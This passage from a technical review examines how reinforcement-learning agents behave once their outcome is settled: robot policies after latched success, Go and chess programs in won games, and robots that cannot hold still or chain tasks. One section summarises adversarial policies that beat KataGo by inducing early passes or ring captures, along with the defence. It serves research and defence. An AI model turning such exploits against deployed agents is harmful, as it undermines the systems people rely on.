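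If all four robots get the cup onto the saucer, every advantage is 0 and the group produces no update, even if three of the cups later end up on the floor. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) calls such a group degenerate and defines a quality objective alongside the success objective. A quality score could in principle separate the run that kept its cup on the saucer from the three that didn't. It is more common to discard the group, as *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) does. It also stops training on one set of tasks after 20 steps instead of 50, because by then every run was succeeding in nearly every group. Training stops at that point regardless of what the robots do to their results after succeeding.

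### Why +1 for a knock does not teach knocking

After success, GRPO gives +1 to careful actions as well as to those that knock cups over, so on average it doesn't train robots to knock cups over.

Consider a single state after success with two possible actions. The robot knocks the cup with probability 0.1 and leaves it alone with probability 0.9, and one adjustable number θ, the log-odds of knocking, sets both probabilities. GRPO makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to its advantage. With an advantage of +1, a sampled knock pushes θ up by 0.9, and a sampled "leave it" pushes θ down by 0.1. The knock gets a much bigger push but happens much less often:

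0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

Zhao and colleagues give a general formula in which later actions contribute to the expected update through the covariance between the run's outcome and the remaining gradient terms. Once the outcome is settled, this covariance is zero, so later actions contribute nothing to the expected update. Their theorem concerns the later steps of failed runs, but the same reasoning applies when success is certain. The result assumes data from the current policy and does not account for the clipping that practical algorithms add.

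The cancellation is only approximate in a real batch, though, because the batch is finite. If 3 out of 10 sampled actions are knocks instead of 1, the average push on θ is (3 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.1)/10 = +0.2, and knocking becomes more likely. The next batch starts from the new probability. Because the reward is the same whether or not the agent knocks, it doesn't correct the change, and the policy can drift from batch to batch.

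Clipping limits how far the policy can drift on each batch of data. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, used a version of GRPO that stops reinforcing an action with positive advantage once its probability is 28% higher than it was under the policy that collected the data. If a knock after success had a 10% probability, its own gradient could raise that to roughly 12.8% from one batch. But each new batch measures the limit from the updated policy, so clipping doesn't stop drift over many batches.

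### What else moves the policy

Besides sampling noise, the use of a single network also influences behavior after success. The same network produces the actions before and after success, so an update meant for one changes the other. For example, a gripper beside an upright cup looks much the same just before a grasp and just after a release. If training strengthens the tendency to close on the cup before the grasp, the robot may also grab at it after the release. Later updates would tend to correct a harmful side effect like this if it happened before success, because it would lower the reward, but after a latched success it doesn't.

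Some training objectives also contain a pull towards a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, write the contribution of each step as

(clipped GRPO term) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL measures how far the current policy π has moved from the reference π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At a step whose true advantage is zero, the KL term is a consistent force towards the reference policy. How much care that preserves depends on the reference. If it learned from demonstrations in which people placed the cup and then backed the arm away, the pull helps. If the recordings stopped at the moment of success, the reference is itself guessing from other situations.

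This pull is often absent. Li and colleagues removed it because it uses memory and might limit exploration, and *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* sets its weight to zero.

An entropy bonus is more worrying. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and designers reward it to keep an agent exploring. With a bonus of strength α, the best policy chooses actions with probability

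π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after action a plus the expected future entropy bonuses. After a latched success, no action changes the future reward. If none changes the future entropy either, Q is the same for all of them and the best policy is uniformly random.

Suppose there are five commands and one of them knocks the cup over. A robot that picks commands uniformly at random has a 20% chance of knocking it over at each step, so the chance that the cup survives ten steps is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the chance of a knock were 1% per step, the cup would have about a 90% chance of surviving. OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, picks each component of a movement from 256 bins that span most of the range of commands in its training data, so picking bins uniformly at random would make the arm jerk about.

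The condition on future entropy matters because if a fallen cup ended the run, the agent would lose all the later bonuses by knocking it over and would have a reason to avoid doing so. In a run of fixed length where the same commands stay available, the agent loses nothing by knocking the cup over. The bonus pushes the policy toward complete randomness, but in practice training may never get there, because a small bonus changes the policy slowly and other influences interfere.

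With both a bonus and a reference pull, and ignoring effects on later steps, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(β/(α + β))

which is a flattened copy of the reference. If the reference knocks the cup 1% of the time and leaves it alone otherwise, equal weights on the two terms raise that to about 9%.

### Masking the steps after success

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RLinf-VLA*, treat the steps after success as a design choice and test the alternatives. Their software, part of the RLinf framework, offers three ways to collect runs:

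- With fixed episode length, every copy of the environment runs to the step limit and they all reset together.
- With partial reset, each copy resets as soon as its own run ends, whether by success or at the limit.
- With a valid action mask, every copy runs to the limit, but the loss includes only the steps up to task completion.

Zang and colleagues used partial reset with PPO, which unlike GRPO trains an estimate of the value of each state. On the ManiSkill simulator, each copy ran for 160 steps per round of data collection, with an episode limit of 80. In those 160 steps, a robot that always succeeds in 30 would make two attempts under fixed episode length, but under partial reset it would complete five and begin a sixth. Partial reset gave a higher success rate for the same number of training steps with both models they tried, OpenVLA and its successor OpenVLA-OFT. They attribute this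 to the objective, which only required the robot to succeed once. The gain in efficiency comes from removing all experience of what follows success.

For GRPO they used the mask, since GRPO needs runs that start together and has no value estimate to tell it that the outcome is settled. If run i first succeeds at step Tᵢ, its contribution to the objective becomes

(1/Tᵢ) × (sum of the clipped GRPO terms from step 1 to step Tᵢ)

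A failed run has no completion step, so all its steps count towards the loss. Dividing by Tᵢ, called length normalisation, is a separate option. Suppose the limit is 512 steps and a run succeeds at step 128. With masking alone, that run contributes 128 terms to the loss and a failed run contributes 512, so the failed run has more influence. Dividing by length gives the two runs equal total weight.

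On LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the mask consistently improved the success-once rate, and adding length normalisation improved it further. On ManiSkill, neither showed a clear benefit. Zang and colleagues say only that the effect depends on the task. Run length is one plausible reason, because their main LIBERO runs lasted 512 steps and their ManiSkill runs 80, so the LIBERO runs could contain far more irrelevant steps. They also sampled actions more randomly on LIBERO, at a temperature of 1.6 instead of 1.0, which would add noise to any steps left in the loss.

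Crediting actions taken after success can't fully explain why GRPO performs worse than PPO on robots. Zang and colleagues' GRPO runs already used the mask, but on ManiSkill with OpenVLA they reached 84.38%, compared with 96.09% for PPO. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) also found that PPO consistently beat GRPO at picking up and placing objects. They suggest that GRPO's estimates become unstable because each action changes the situation for the next.

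For the second run in the group of four, the different rules credit the robot's actions as follows:

| Training rule | Steps 1–40, placing the cup | Step 60, knocking it over |
|---|---|---|
| Latched success, every step in the loss | +1 | +1 |
| Latched success, later steps masked | +1 | no credit or blame |
| Run stops at success | +1 | never happens in training |
| Success at end, every step in the loss | −0.58 | −0.58 |

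Masking removes the +1 from actions taken after success, whether the robot knocks something or backs off gently, but it doesn't give the knock a −1. If the per-step loss also includes the pull towards a reference model, as in the formula that Xu and colleagues use, masking a step removes that pull too. The policy's behaviour after success is then a by-product of updates made for earlier steps. It could be more careful than without the mask if noise was making it careless, or less careful if the pull towards the reference was keeping the arm still.

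### Other ways of handling the same steps

Li and colleagues don't mask steps after success, because their training episodes stop when the task is complete. Their program drops each finished environment from the batch and continues with the others. Each episode gets a single reward of 1 or 0, which applies to every action token in it.

A program that ends episodes at success can still run a few actions afterward, because many VLAs output commands in chunks. Li and colleagues used chunks of 8 commands on LIBERO and 25 on RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. If a task succeeds on the first command of a 25-command chunk, 24 remain. The software of Zang and colleagues can either reset immediately or finish the chunk first, which adds a short run of post-success steps.

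Outcome credit also doesn't depend on how a robot reached the goal. Li and colleagues trained a robot to move a can next to a pot, starting from demonstrations in which the robot grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can into place instead. They present pushing as a more efficient solution that the robot discovered, and it may well be one for this task. But both methods earned the same reward, so training would not have favored grasping even if a pushed can were more likely to keep sliding.

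Zhao and colleagues (2026) mask steps in failed runs and leave successful runs untouched. Their example is a robot that loses its grip on a hammer and spends the rest of the run trying to pick it up again. Ordinary GRPO penalises the attempts to recover as heavily as the slip. Their method uses a vision-language model to find the last visible error in each failed run from which the robot didn't recover, and doesn't penalise the steps after it. Average success over seven tasks rose from 65.01% to 68.64%.

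Choosing which steps to drop mattered. On the hammer task, their method reached 81.25%, full GRPO 74.22%, and cutting off the blame at random points 71.88%. On a block handover task, even random cuts beat full GRPO, by 41.41% to 34.77%. The choice is much easier for steps after success, because the simulator records exactly when the success condition first held.

Xu and colleagues' method can reintroduce post-success steps into training. When a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead, a vision-language model relabels the run as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". The robot hasn't completed its original task, so it keeps moving after the tape is in the bowl. Because the GRPO sum covers the whole run, those later movements also get credit, even though the relabeled task was already complete.

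The effect of these training choices on what happens after success is largely unmeasured. Unless they state otherwise, Zang and colleagues report success once, which counts an episode as successful if the robot completes the task at any point. Their average of 98.11% across 130 LIBERO tasks would therefore include a robot that finished its task and then undid it. Li and colleagues stop their training runs at completion, so those runs can't show such a loss. Testing whether masking makes robots more or less likely to undo a finished task would require training the same policy with and without the mask, letting the test runs continue to the step limit, and comparing success at end, which counts only tasks still complete at the final step. The main results of these papers don't include this comparison. Shukla and colleagues' fridge-opening policy shows how far success once can exceed success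 at end, but there is no masked version to compare it with.

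## Games that are already won

In Go and chess, one side is often almost certain to win long before the game ends. Play continues, and most programs train on a reward that depends only on who wins. This makes the two games a clean test of what an agent does once the result is nearly certain. The board changes only when a player moves, and anyone can replay the moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Players capture stones by surrounding them, and at the end they score a point for every intersection that their stones occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, because Black moves first. The player with more points wins, and the margin doesn't affect the result.

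### Why a winning program gives away points

AlphaGo was the first program to beat top professionals at Go, and Leela Zero is an open-source program that reproduces the design of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. Both choose moves by their estimated probability of winning. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) points out that such programs choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin. A follow-up, *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019), cites as examples moves 210 and 214 of a game in *Invisible*, Antti Törmänen's book on AlphaGo, and many other games in the book that did not end in resignation.

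They model the probability of winning as an S-shaped curve:

ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is the expected difference in points on the board, k is the komi (positive for White, negative for Black), and x is any extra bonus for the player to move. The lead is α + k, and β is larger when the final score is more certain.

Suppose β is 1 and a mistake costs two points. If the program leads by half a point, the mistake cuts its probability of winning from 62% to 18%. If it leads by 10.5 points, the same mistake cuts the probability from 99.997% to 99.980%. Errors in the network's estimates can easily exceed that drop of about 0.02 percentage points, so the program has almost no basis for choosing the better move. This is close to the indifference of an agent after a latched success, except that a big enough mistake would still lose the game.

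Leela Zero and similar programs also get less practice at finishing won games. They learn by playing against themselves, and according to *SAI* (2019) those games usually end when the losing side resigns.

Some of the lost points may come from playing safely. A program rewarded only for winning should give up two points if that removes a threat and raises its probability of winning from 98% to 99%. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) notes that strong human players in many strategy games also favour simple options when they are winning. But safety doesn't explain all the lost points. Michael Redmond, a professional who recorded commentaries on AlphaGo's games against itself, often found the winning side letting a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point over the last 20 moves, when the result was no longer in doubt and giving up points did not make the win any safer.

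### Judging moves under an imaginary handicap

SAI, the program that Morandin and colleagues built from Leela Zero, learns α and β instead of a single probability of winning. When it is ahead, it can compare moves as if it had to give its opponent extra points. It first finds the handicap that would bring its probability of winning in the current position s part of the way to 50%:

ρ_s(x_η) = η × 0.5 + (1 − η) × ρ_s(0)

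It does this for two settings of η, called λ and μ, with λ at least as large as μ. The value of a possible future position r is then the average height of that position's curve between the two handicaps:

ν(r) = 1/(x_λ − x_μ) × ∫ ρ_r(u) du, from x_μ to x_λ

If λ and μ are equal, the value is simply ρ_r(x_λ). Setting both to 0 gives the ordinary probability of winning, and setting both to 1 makes the program treat every position as even. For the program that leads by 10.5 points, the choice of settings changes how much the two-point mistake matters:

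| Settings | Value if the lead stays at 10.5 | Value if it falls to 8.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 0.99997 | 0.99980 | 0.0002 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 0.934 | 0.797 | 0.137 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.381 |

Morandin and colleagues tested these settings on a 9×9 board with three strong networks. In the results below, the strong networks played White against a much weaker one, and the margin is an average over the games they won.

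| Settings | Games won | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 96.8% | 12.3 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 96.5% | 16.6 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

At λ = 1 and μ = 0, the program's margin more than doubled and its win rate hardly changed, so most of the points it gave up in ordinary play had done little to protect its wins. The higher settings reduced the win rate, which means that some caution was useful.

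The win rate fell much more against an equal opponent. Playing Black against themselves, the strong networks won 30.0% of games with ordinary values and 11.5% with λ = 1 and μ = 0. This is partly because the handicap reverses when the program is behind, so it overestimates its chances in a losing position. When the researchers switched to the new values only above a 70% estimated probability of winning, Black won 32.0% of games and increased its average margin by 3.4 points. Under the same rule, White's win rate fell from 69.2% to 64.3%, but the three networks differed from one another by more than that.

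Two strong amateurs also judged 40 games without knowing which program had played them. In half, a strong Leela Zero network beat SAI's weak network. In the other half, SAI's strongest network, playing with λ = 1 and μ = 0, beat the same opponent. Leela Zero's average margin was 6.3 points and SAI's was 16.0. The judges found no inferior moves by the winner in 55% of Leela Zero's games and 90% of SAI's. However, Leela Zero won all 200 of the games its sample came from, while SAI won 194 of 200. Because the two programs used different networks, the comparison within SAI's networks is better evidence about the value function.

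A narrow win can also hide a program's strength. In a match against Oh Chimin, a Korean player of about professional strength, SAI used ordinary values and won the first game by 2.5 points. *SAI* reports signs of inferior moves from move 20 onwards. SAI gave up 2 and 4 points of komi in the next two games and won both.

### Adding a small reward for score

KataGo, the program that Wu introduced in 2019, adds a limited reward for score to the reward for winning. If x is the final score difference, its search maximises the expected value of

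U(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the score the network predicts at the start of the search, and c is the weight given to score. Wu began the main training run with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days.

The score term lies between −c and c, so with c at 0.4 any win is worth more than 0.6 and any loss less than −0.6. On a full-size board, finishing two points above the expected score adds about 0.027, as much as raising the probability of winning by 1.3 percentage points. Finishing 40 points above it adds about 0.29, only 11 times as much for 20 times the points. The program therefore has an incentive to take likely small gains but not to gamble heavily on a large win. Because x₀ moves with the expected score, two extra points are worth as much when the program leads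 by 30 as when it leads by 3.

Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. The term also gives the program something to learn from decided positions. KataGo's training games run to the end without resignation, and Wu notes that score can provide a good signal even when the winner is clear. However, once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, the software keeps only a fraction of the positions for training, falling to 10% as that chance approaches zero.

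### Training on score alone

A program that maximises only the expected score can choose a move that will probably lose. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, and another wins by 40.5 points 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 3.5. The first has an expected score of 0.45 and the second 0.90. Morandin and colleagues give this as a reason not to reward score, since the search averages values over many possible continuations. Researchers also commonly argue that training would be unstable because a single point can change the winner.

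Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, noted that nobody had published evidence for this belief, so they trained a version of Leela Zero on a 9×9 board to predict only the score. It learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. After 1.4 million games of self-play, its best network won 48% of games against a SAI network rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. One SAI training run with a similar number of games produced much stronger networks.

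The score-only program also lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, despite having a clear advantage in several games. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its lead instead of settling for a narrow win, and it lost as a result. The program came from a single training run, so a different set-up might do better, but the expected-score calculation predicts this overreaching.

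### Slow wins in chess

Chess has no winning margin, but a program can take longer than necessary to win. Leela Chess Zero, an adaptation of Leela Zero, can reach positions in which many moves preserve the win, and its developers call play that makes no progress towards winning "shuffling". Shuffling risks a draw, because a player can claim one after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

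Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra network output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped that the search could use it to find shorter wins and shuffle less, but the announcement reports no test of this. The bonus for shorter wins was still off by default in a later test release, *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.26.0-rc1*. The project's *Engine parameters* lists a maximum bonus of 0.03, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Like SAI's threshold, the bonus affects play only when one side is well ahead, in this case when the estimated result is above 0.80 or below −0.80.

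In *On the Road to Perfection*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela Chess Zero with tablebases, which are databases of solved endgames. Using 400 simulations per move, a strong network made no mistakes in three-piece endgames and 36 mistakes in about 2.06 million positions with a king and queen on each side. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a move that delayed checkmate but kept the win was correct. They left open how often such delays would lead to a draw under the fifty-move rule.

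When Leela Chess Zero first used tablebases itself, it could look up whether a position was won only immediately after a capture or a pawn move (Leela Chess Zero, *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame*, 2018). In a seven-piece position with a 99% chance of winning, it might give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase listed as won, which counted as a 100% chance. It then had to play that position without help, and often enough it drew or lost a game that it would otherwise have won or drawn. The 100% figure assumed perfect play from then on. An absorbing success state makes a similar assumption, that a robot won't knock over its cup after succeeding.

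### Passing before the board is clear

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. The board often still contains dead stones, which their owner can't save from capture. Human players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before scoring. Computer programs often use Tromp–Taylor rules instead, which score the board as it stands. An enemy stone left inside a player's territory can stop the surrounding empty points from counting, so the player has to capture it before passing. *SAI* notes that players can continue a finished game until both methods give the same result, and that these extra moves don't change the score under the Chinese rules.

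Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. The opponent secures one corner and scatters stones through the much larger area KataGo surrounds. KataGo passes, the opponent passes too, and the game ends. KataGo's area doesn't count because the opponent's stones are still in it. The opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search, and that network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. The opponent loses to human amateurs, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched only 8 positions per move, the opponent still won 88% of games if it simulated that search exactly, but 15% if it used a simpler model of KataGo.

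This differs from giving away a few points, because KataGo lost the game by passing. Its reward favored continuing to play, but the network incorrectly evaluated the position as ready to score.

Go players can reasonably object that KataGo had won these games by human standards and that the attack exploits a scoring technicality. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo's training and settings used Tromp–Taylor rules. According to Wu, however, the training rules made an exception so that players did not have to capture stones inside "pass-alive" territory, which stays safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. The network thus had to distinguish provably safe territory from territory that any competent player could defend, which may have made the error more likely. The attack reveals little about KataGo's skill at ordinary Go, but it shows that the network could fail to recognise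 when the game was finished under the rules in force.

The defence was a fixed rule that allowed KataGo to pass only when all its legal moves lay inside its own pass-alive territory. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against KataGo with this rule. The rule had little effect on KataGo's general strength. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both searched 2,048 positions per move.

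### A winning position can still be lost

A Go program can still lose a winning position before the game ends, whereas a robot whose success has latched keeps its reward whatever it does next. The program's reward depends on the final result, like a success-at-end score, so it has a reason to protect the win even when it has none to protect the margin. Endgame moves that give up points are therefore poor evidence of what the program would do if its win were already recorded.

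An agent's estimate that it has won can also be badly wrong. After adding the passing defence, Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker that gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the defended version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

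FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* analyses a game in which KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% by move 9. KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with simple moves at any point before move 189, but it did not play them. In another game, its estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, then rose above 99% at move 254. The attacker captured KataGo's group at move 273.

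## Robots after the goal is reached

After a robot reaches its goal, objects on the table can still roll, slide or fall without any further action, and the robot's arm still has to move after it lets go. Many robot evaluations stop at the first sign of success, so they can't show whether the result lasted.

### Success that lasts for one step

*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* describes simulated tasks in which a language-model agent called learned skills one after another, such as opening a drawer and placing a block. The scoring program included a condition that the goal hold for 300 steps, or 15 seconds at 20 steps per second. This condition never affected a result, because the program that ran the skills interrupted them at the first step that met the goal, and the agent then ended the episode. In tests with altered starting points, goals or combinations of skills, all 173 successful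 episodes with an agent in charge ended after the goal had been met for one step. So did all 22 successes in which a fixed rule chose the skills.

One of the 173 was the block still falling at 1.66 metres per second when it counted as stored. An object in free fall reaches that speed after about 14 centimetres, so the robot had probably dropped the block from at least that height. Many of the other goals, such as an open drawer or a peg in its hole, seem likely to last, but the experiment didn't measure whether they did.

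A hold condition also has to be long enough to matter. In a separate set of tests, the same researchers counted a drawer as open only if it stayed open for three consecutive steps, which is less than 0.04 seconds at 80 steps per second.

Checking only the final state can also mislead. Before using their skills, the researchers ran each policy alone for 1.5 times as long as the demonstration and checked whether its goal held at the end. One policy had to turn a peg and hold it ready for insertion. It reached this position in all 12 runs, between steps 347 and 384, but lost it before the check at step 570 and scored 0 out of 12.

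The agent could have used this policy by moving on to insertion as soon as the peg was ready, but the test report included advice against using it, and the agent always started with a policy that had scored 8 out of 12. With the objects in shifted positions, the system solved one of eight layouts. A version without the test reports, which tried the zero-scoring policy first in four layouts, solved all eight. The two versions also had different numbers of policies, so the reports may not explain the whole difference. Success once was the more useful score for this policy because another skill was ready to take over, and success at end would have been the right score if nothing had taken over.

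### Both scores for the same policy

Shukla and colleagues reported both scores for picking up objects as well as for opening the fridge. To succeed at picking, their robot must hold the object, bring its arm back to a resting pose and be almost still, without exceeding a limit on cumulative collision force. From then on, it only has to stay where it is until step 200. These are the results for the nine objects in a tidying chore, in apartment layouts that the robot had trained in:

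| Policy | Success once | Success at end | Dropped the object after success | Exceeded the force limit after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one policy per object | 81.75% | 73.41% | 0.20% | 8.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, one policy for all objects | 71.63% | 59.13% | 0.30% | 12.20% |
| Imitation of recorded runs | 61.11% | 59.42% | 0.20% | 1.49% |

Almost all the losses came from collisions. For one object, the policy trained on it scored 81.65% on success once but only 52.78% on success at end. Few runs were labeled as drops, but that label covers only runs that stayed under the force limit, so some collisions may also have knocked the object loose.

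Of the runs that succeeded at some point, 10% later lost that success with the policies trained per object, 17% with the policy for all objects and 3% with the imitation policy. The training data may explain why the imitation policy did better. Shukla and colleagues trained it only on runs in which the robot grasped the object, returned to rest and never dropped the object or exceeded the force limit, even after success. They chose the reinforcement-learning policies by how often they succeeded at least once in a run, whether or not the success lasted.

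Similar filtering didn't stop the imitation policy from losing almost all of its successes on the fridge task by the end of the episode. That test used apartment layouts held back from training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Clean examples may help only in situations similar to the ones they show.

In this benchmark, placing an object also counts as success only after the gripper has let go and the arm and torso are back at rest. Some accidents that might otherwise come after success therefore come before it, such as the object rolling out of the goal area while the arm withdraws. Under these conditions, the wrist in the example of the cup on the saucer would knock the cup over before success, and the robot would lose reward for it.

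### A policy with nothing to do

Once the arm is back at rest, the robot only needs to hold still, but its training may never have covered this. A typical demonstration for a vision-language-action model (VLA) starts with an instruction and stops when the task is complete. Some researchers also delete the steps in which the robot doesn't move. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* that this leaves no examples in which the right response is to hold still.

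They tested what such policies do without a meaningful instruction. Their simulated kitchen, LIBERO-Goal, has ten tasks that use the same objects, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and turning on the stove. They ran six trained policies from the same 200 starting states and changed only the instruction. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, and after every step the software checked whether each of the ten goals had been met. A policy counted as not starting only if it completed nothing, touched nothing and kept the gripper within 5 centimetres of its starting position.

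With an empty instruction, all six policies started moving in all 200 runs. Five of them often completed a task that nobody had requested:

| Policy | Success with the normal instruction | Completed any task with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
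| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

Each policy had one or two default tasks. π0.5, Evo-1 and Fast-WAM most often put the bowl on the plate, while NVIDIA's GR00T usually put it on top of the cabinet. The instructions "do something" and "xxx" led to the same tasks.

SmolVLA, the exception, also moved. In 198 of its 200 runs with an empty instruction, it touched the stove first. It was also the least successful policy with normal instructions, so Jang and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had no default task or was worse at completing tasks. Told to "do something", it touched nothing in 153 runs, but its arm still moved, typically by as much as 42 centimetres.

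The instruction determined which task the two GR00T policies did, but not whether they acted. When given the instruction for another task in the same kitchen, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of runs. They also completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs when the instruction was impossible, such as to eat the cream cheese or paint the cabinet red.

Jang and colleagues tried three ways to stop this.

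- A warning in the instruction. They began every instruction with a request to stay still unless it contained a task. None of the policies held still as a result, and SmolVLA's success with normal instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
- A check before the first movement. Their program compared the actions that a policy planned under the given instruction with those it planned under an empty one, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked for five of the six policies but not for π0.5. It runs only once, at the start, so it can't stop a robot that finishes its task later in the run.
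- Training on doing nothing. They fine-tuned GR00T on 200 demonstrations, replacing 15% of the instructions with an empty string, a vague sentence or random letters. For those samples, the correct action was to hold still.

The fine-tuning partly worked. Jang and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds and ran the resulting policies 1,800 times with empty, vague or nonsense instructions. The robot never completed a task, and for each policy and type of instruction it touched nothing in at least 98% of runs. With normal instructions, the success rate stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%. But the arm often drifted, because the policies kept producing tiny movements that added up over 300 steps. Depending on the instruction, the arm drifted no more than 5 centimetres in 87.5–100% of runs with one seed, 25–81% with another and only 1–57% with the third.

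The fine-tuned policies also learned to respond to the form of the instruction, regardless of whether there was anything to do. When an instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, they completed some other task in 66–70% of runs, about as often as without this training (63.5%). A robot that has put the bowl on the plate usually still has the instruction to put it there, and that instruction looks like any other valid one, so this kind of fine-tuning does little to teach the robot to stop. Even slow drift could be a problem if the gripper is a few centimetres from a cup it has just put down.

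*DERAIL* (2026), a study of robots whose instructions change during a task, found that robots may not stop even when explicitly told to. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "remain still", policies often continued with recognisable tasks and sometimes completed them. Even a policy fine-tuned on "remain still" often failed to stop when the researchers switched to that instruction partway through a task. If the gripper was already close to an object, the policy tended to grasp it anyway.

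By contrast, when they replaced the camera images with a constant average image, success fell to almost zero. They conclude that what the robot sees strongly influences what it does next. In normal demonstrations, a gripper close to an object is usually about to grasp it, and few examples show it stopping there. A gripper that has just released a cup is also close to an object, so a robot trained on these demonstrations could pick the cup up again.

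Neither study, however, tested how a policy behaves when its goal is already met. Jang and colleagues checked that none of the ten goals held at the start of their runs, and *DERAIL* switched instructions before the task was complete. A policy might behave better when the bowl is already on the plate, because that scene resembles the end of a demonstration. A direct test would start with the bowl on the plate, instruct the robot to put it there and check whether it was still there 300 steps later.

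### Starting the next task from where the last one ended

A working robot may get a new instruction as soon as it finishes a task, and the position it finished in affects what it can do next. In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) let VLAs complete one LIBERO-Goal task and then gave them the instruction for another. The VLAs almost always succeeded at the second task from its normal starting position, but when they began it after finishing another task, their success rate ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the first task.

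Success was lower when the first task left the gripper pointing in the wrong direction for the second. The average error ranged from 31° to 98° across first tasks, and its correlation with success was −0.80. LIBERO-Goal has only ten tasks, so this correlation is based on few data points. In one outlier, the gripper ended up inside a drawer, and success was low although the angle was only moderately wrong. Another task left the gripper closed.

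A more controlled test supports the same explanation. Wang and colleagues started the robot from a good position for the task and changed one aspect of it at a time. The success rate held up when the gripper was off by up to about 30 millimetres or pointed up to about 20° in the wrong direction. Twisting the gripper around its own axis by 29° one way made no measurable difference, but twisting it about 9° the other way reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points. After a completed task, even the smallest average pointing error was 31°, which is beyond the roughly 20° the policies could handle.

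The arm's position is only part of the problem. With OpenVLA-OFT, one of the three policies, the second task succeeded only 2.2% of the time after the first was complete. When Wang and colleagues moved the robot directly into a position from demonstrations of the second task, without touching the objects, success rose to 49.4%. With the same correction partway through the first task, success was 93–95%. The difference suggests that completing the first task often changes the scene in ways that make the second harder, for example by moving objects away from where they were in the demonstrations.

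Their remedy, also called Causeway, guides the robot back to a position from which it can do the second task:

1. If the gripper still holds an object that the second task doesn't need, Causeway opens it before doing anything else.
2. The gripper moves to a point a short distance from the target position and turns to face the right way. The target comes from demonstrations of the second task.
3. Once the gripper points in the right direction, it moves in to the target. It first waits for the twist around its axis to come within about 17° of the target, but for no more than 20 steps.
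4. Causeway keeps the gripper near the target for up to 15 more steps, then lets the policy continue unaided.

Causeway doesn't send commands to the motors. It changes the policy's internal activations so that the policy itself produces the required movement. For position, it measures how far the planned actions would move the gripper toward the target:

J = (sum of planned movements) · (unit vector toward the target)

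It then calculates which small change δ to the activations would increase J fastest, and adds a step in that direction:

δ = α × ∇J / ‖∇J‖

where α sets the size of the step. Similar calculations control the pointing direction, the twist and the opening of the gripper. The policy's weights don't change, but each planning step takes 2.5 to 2.8 times as long while Causeway is active.

These are the success rates for the second task when its instruction came after the first was complete:

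| Policy | New instruction only | With Causeway |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.1% | 63.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.2% | 55.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3.4% | 32.0% |

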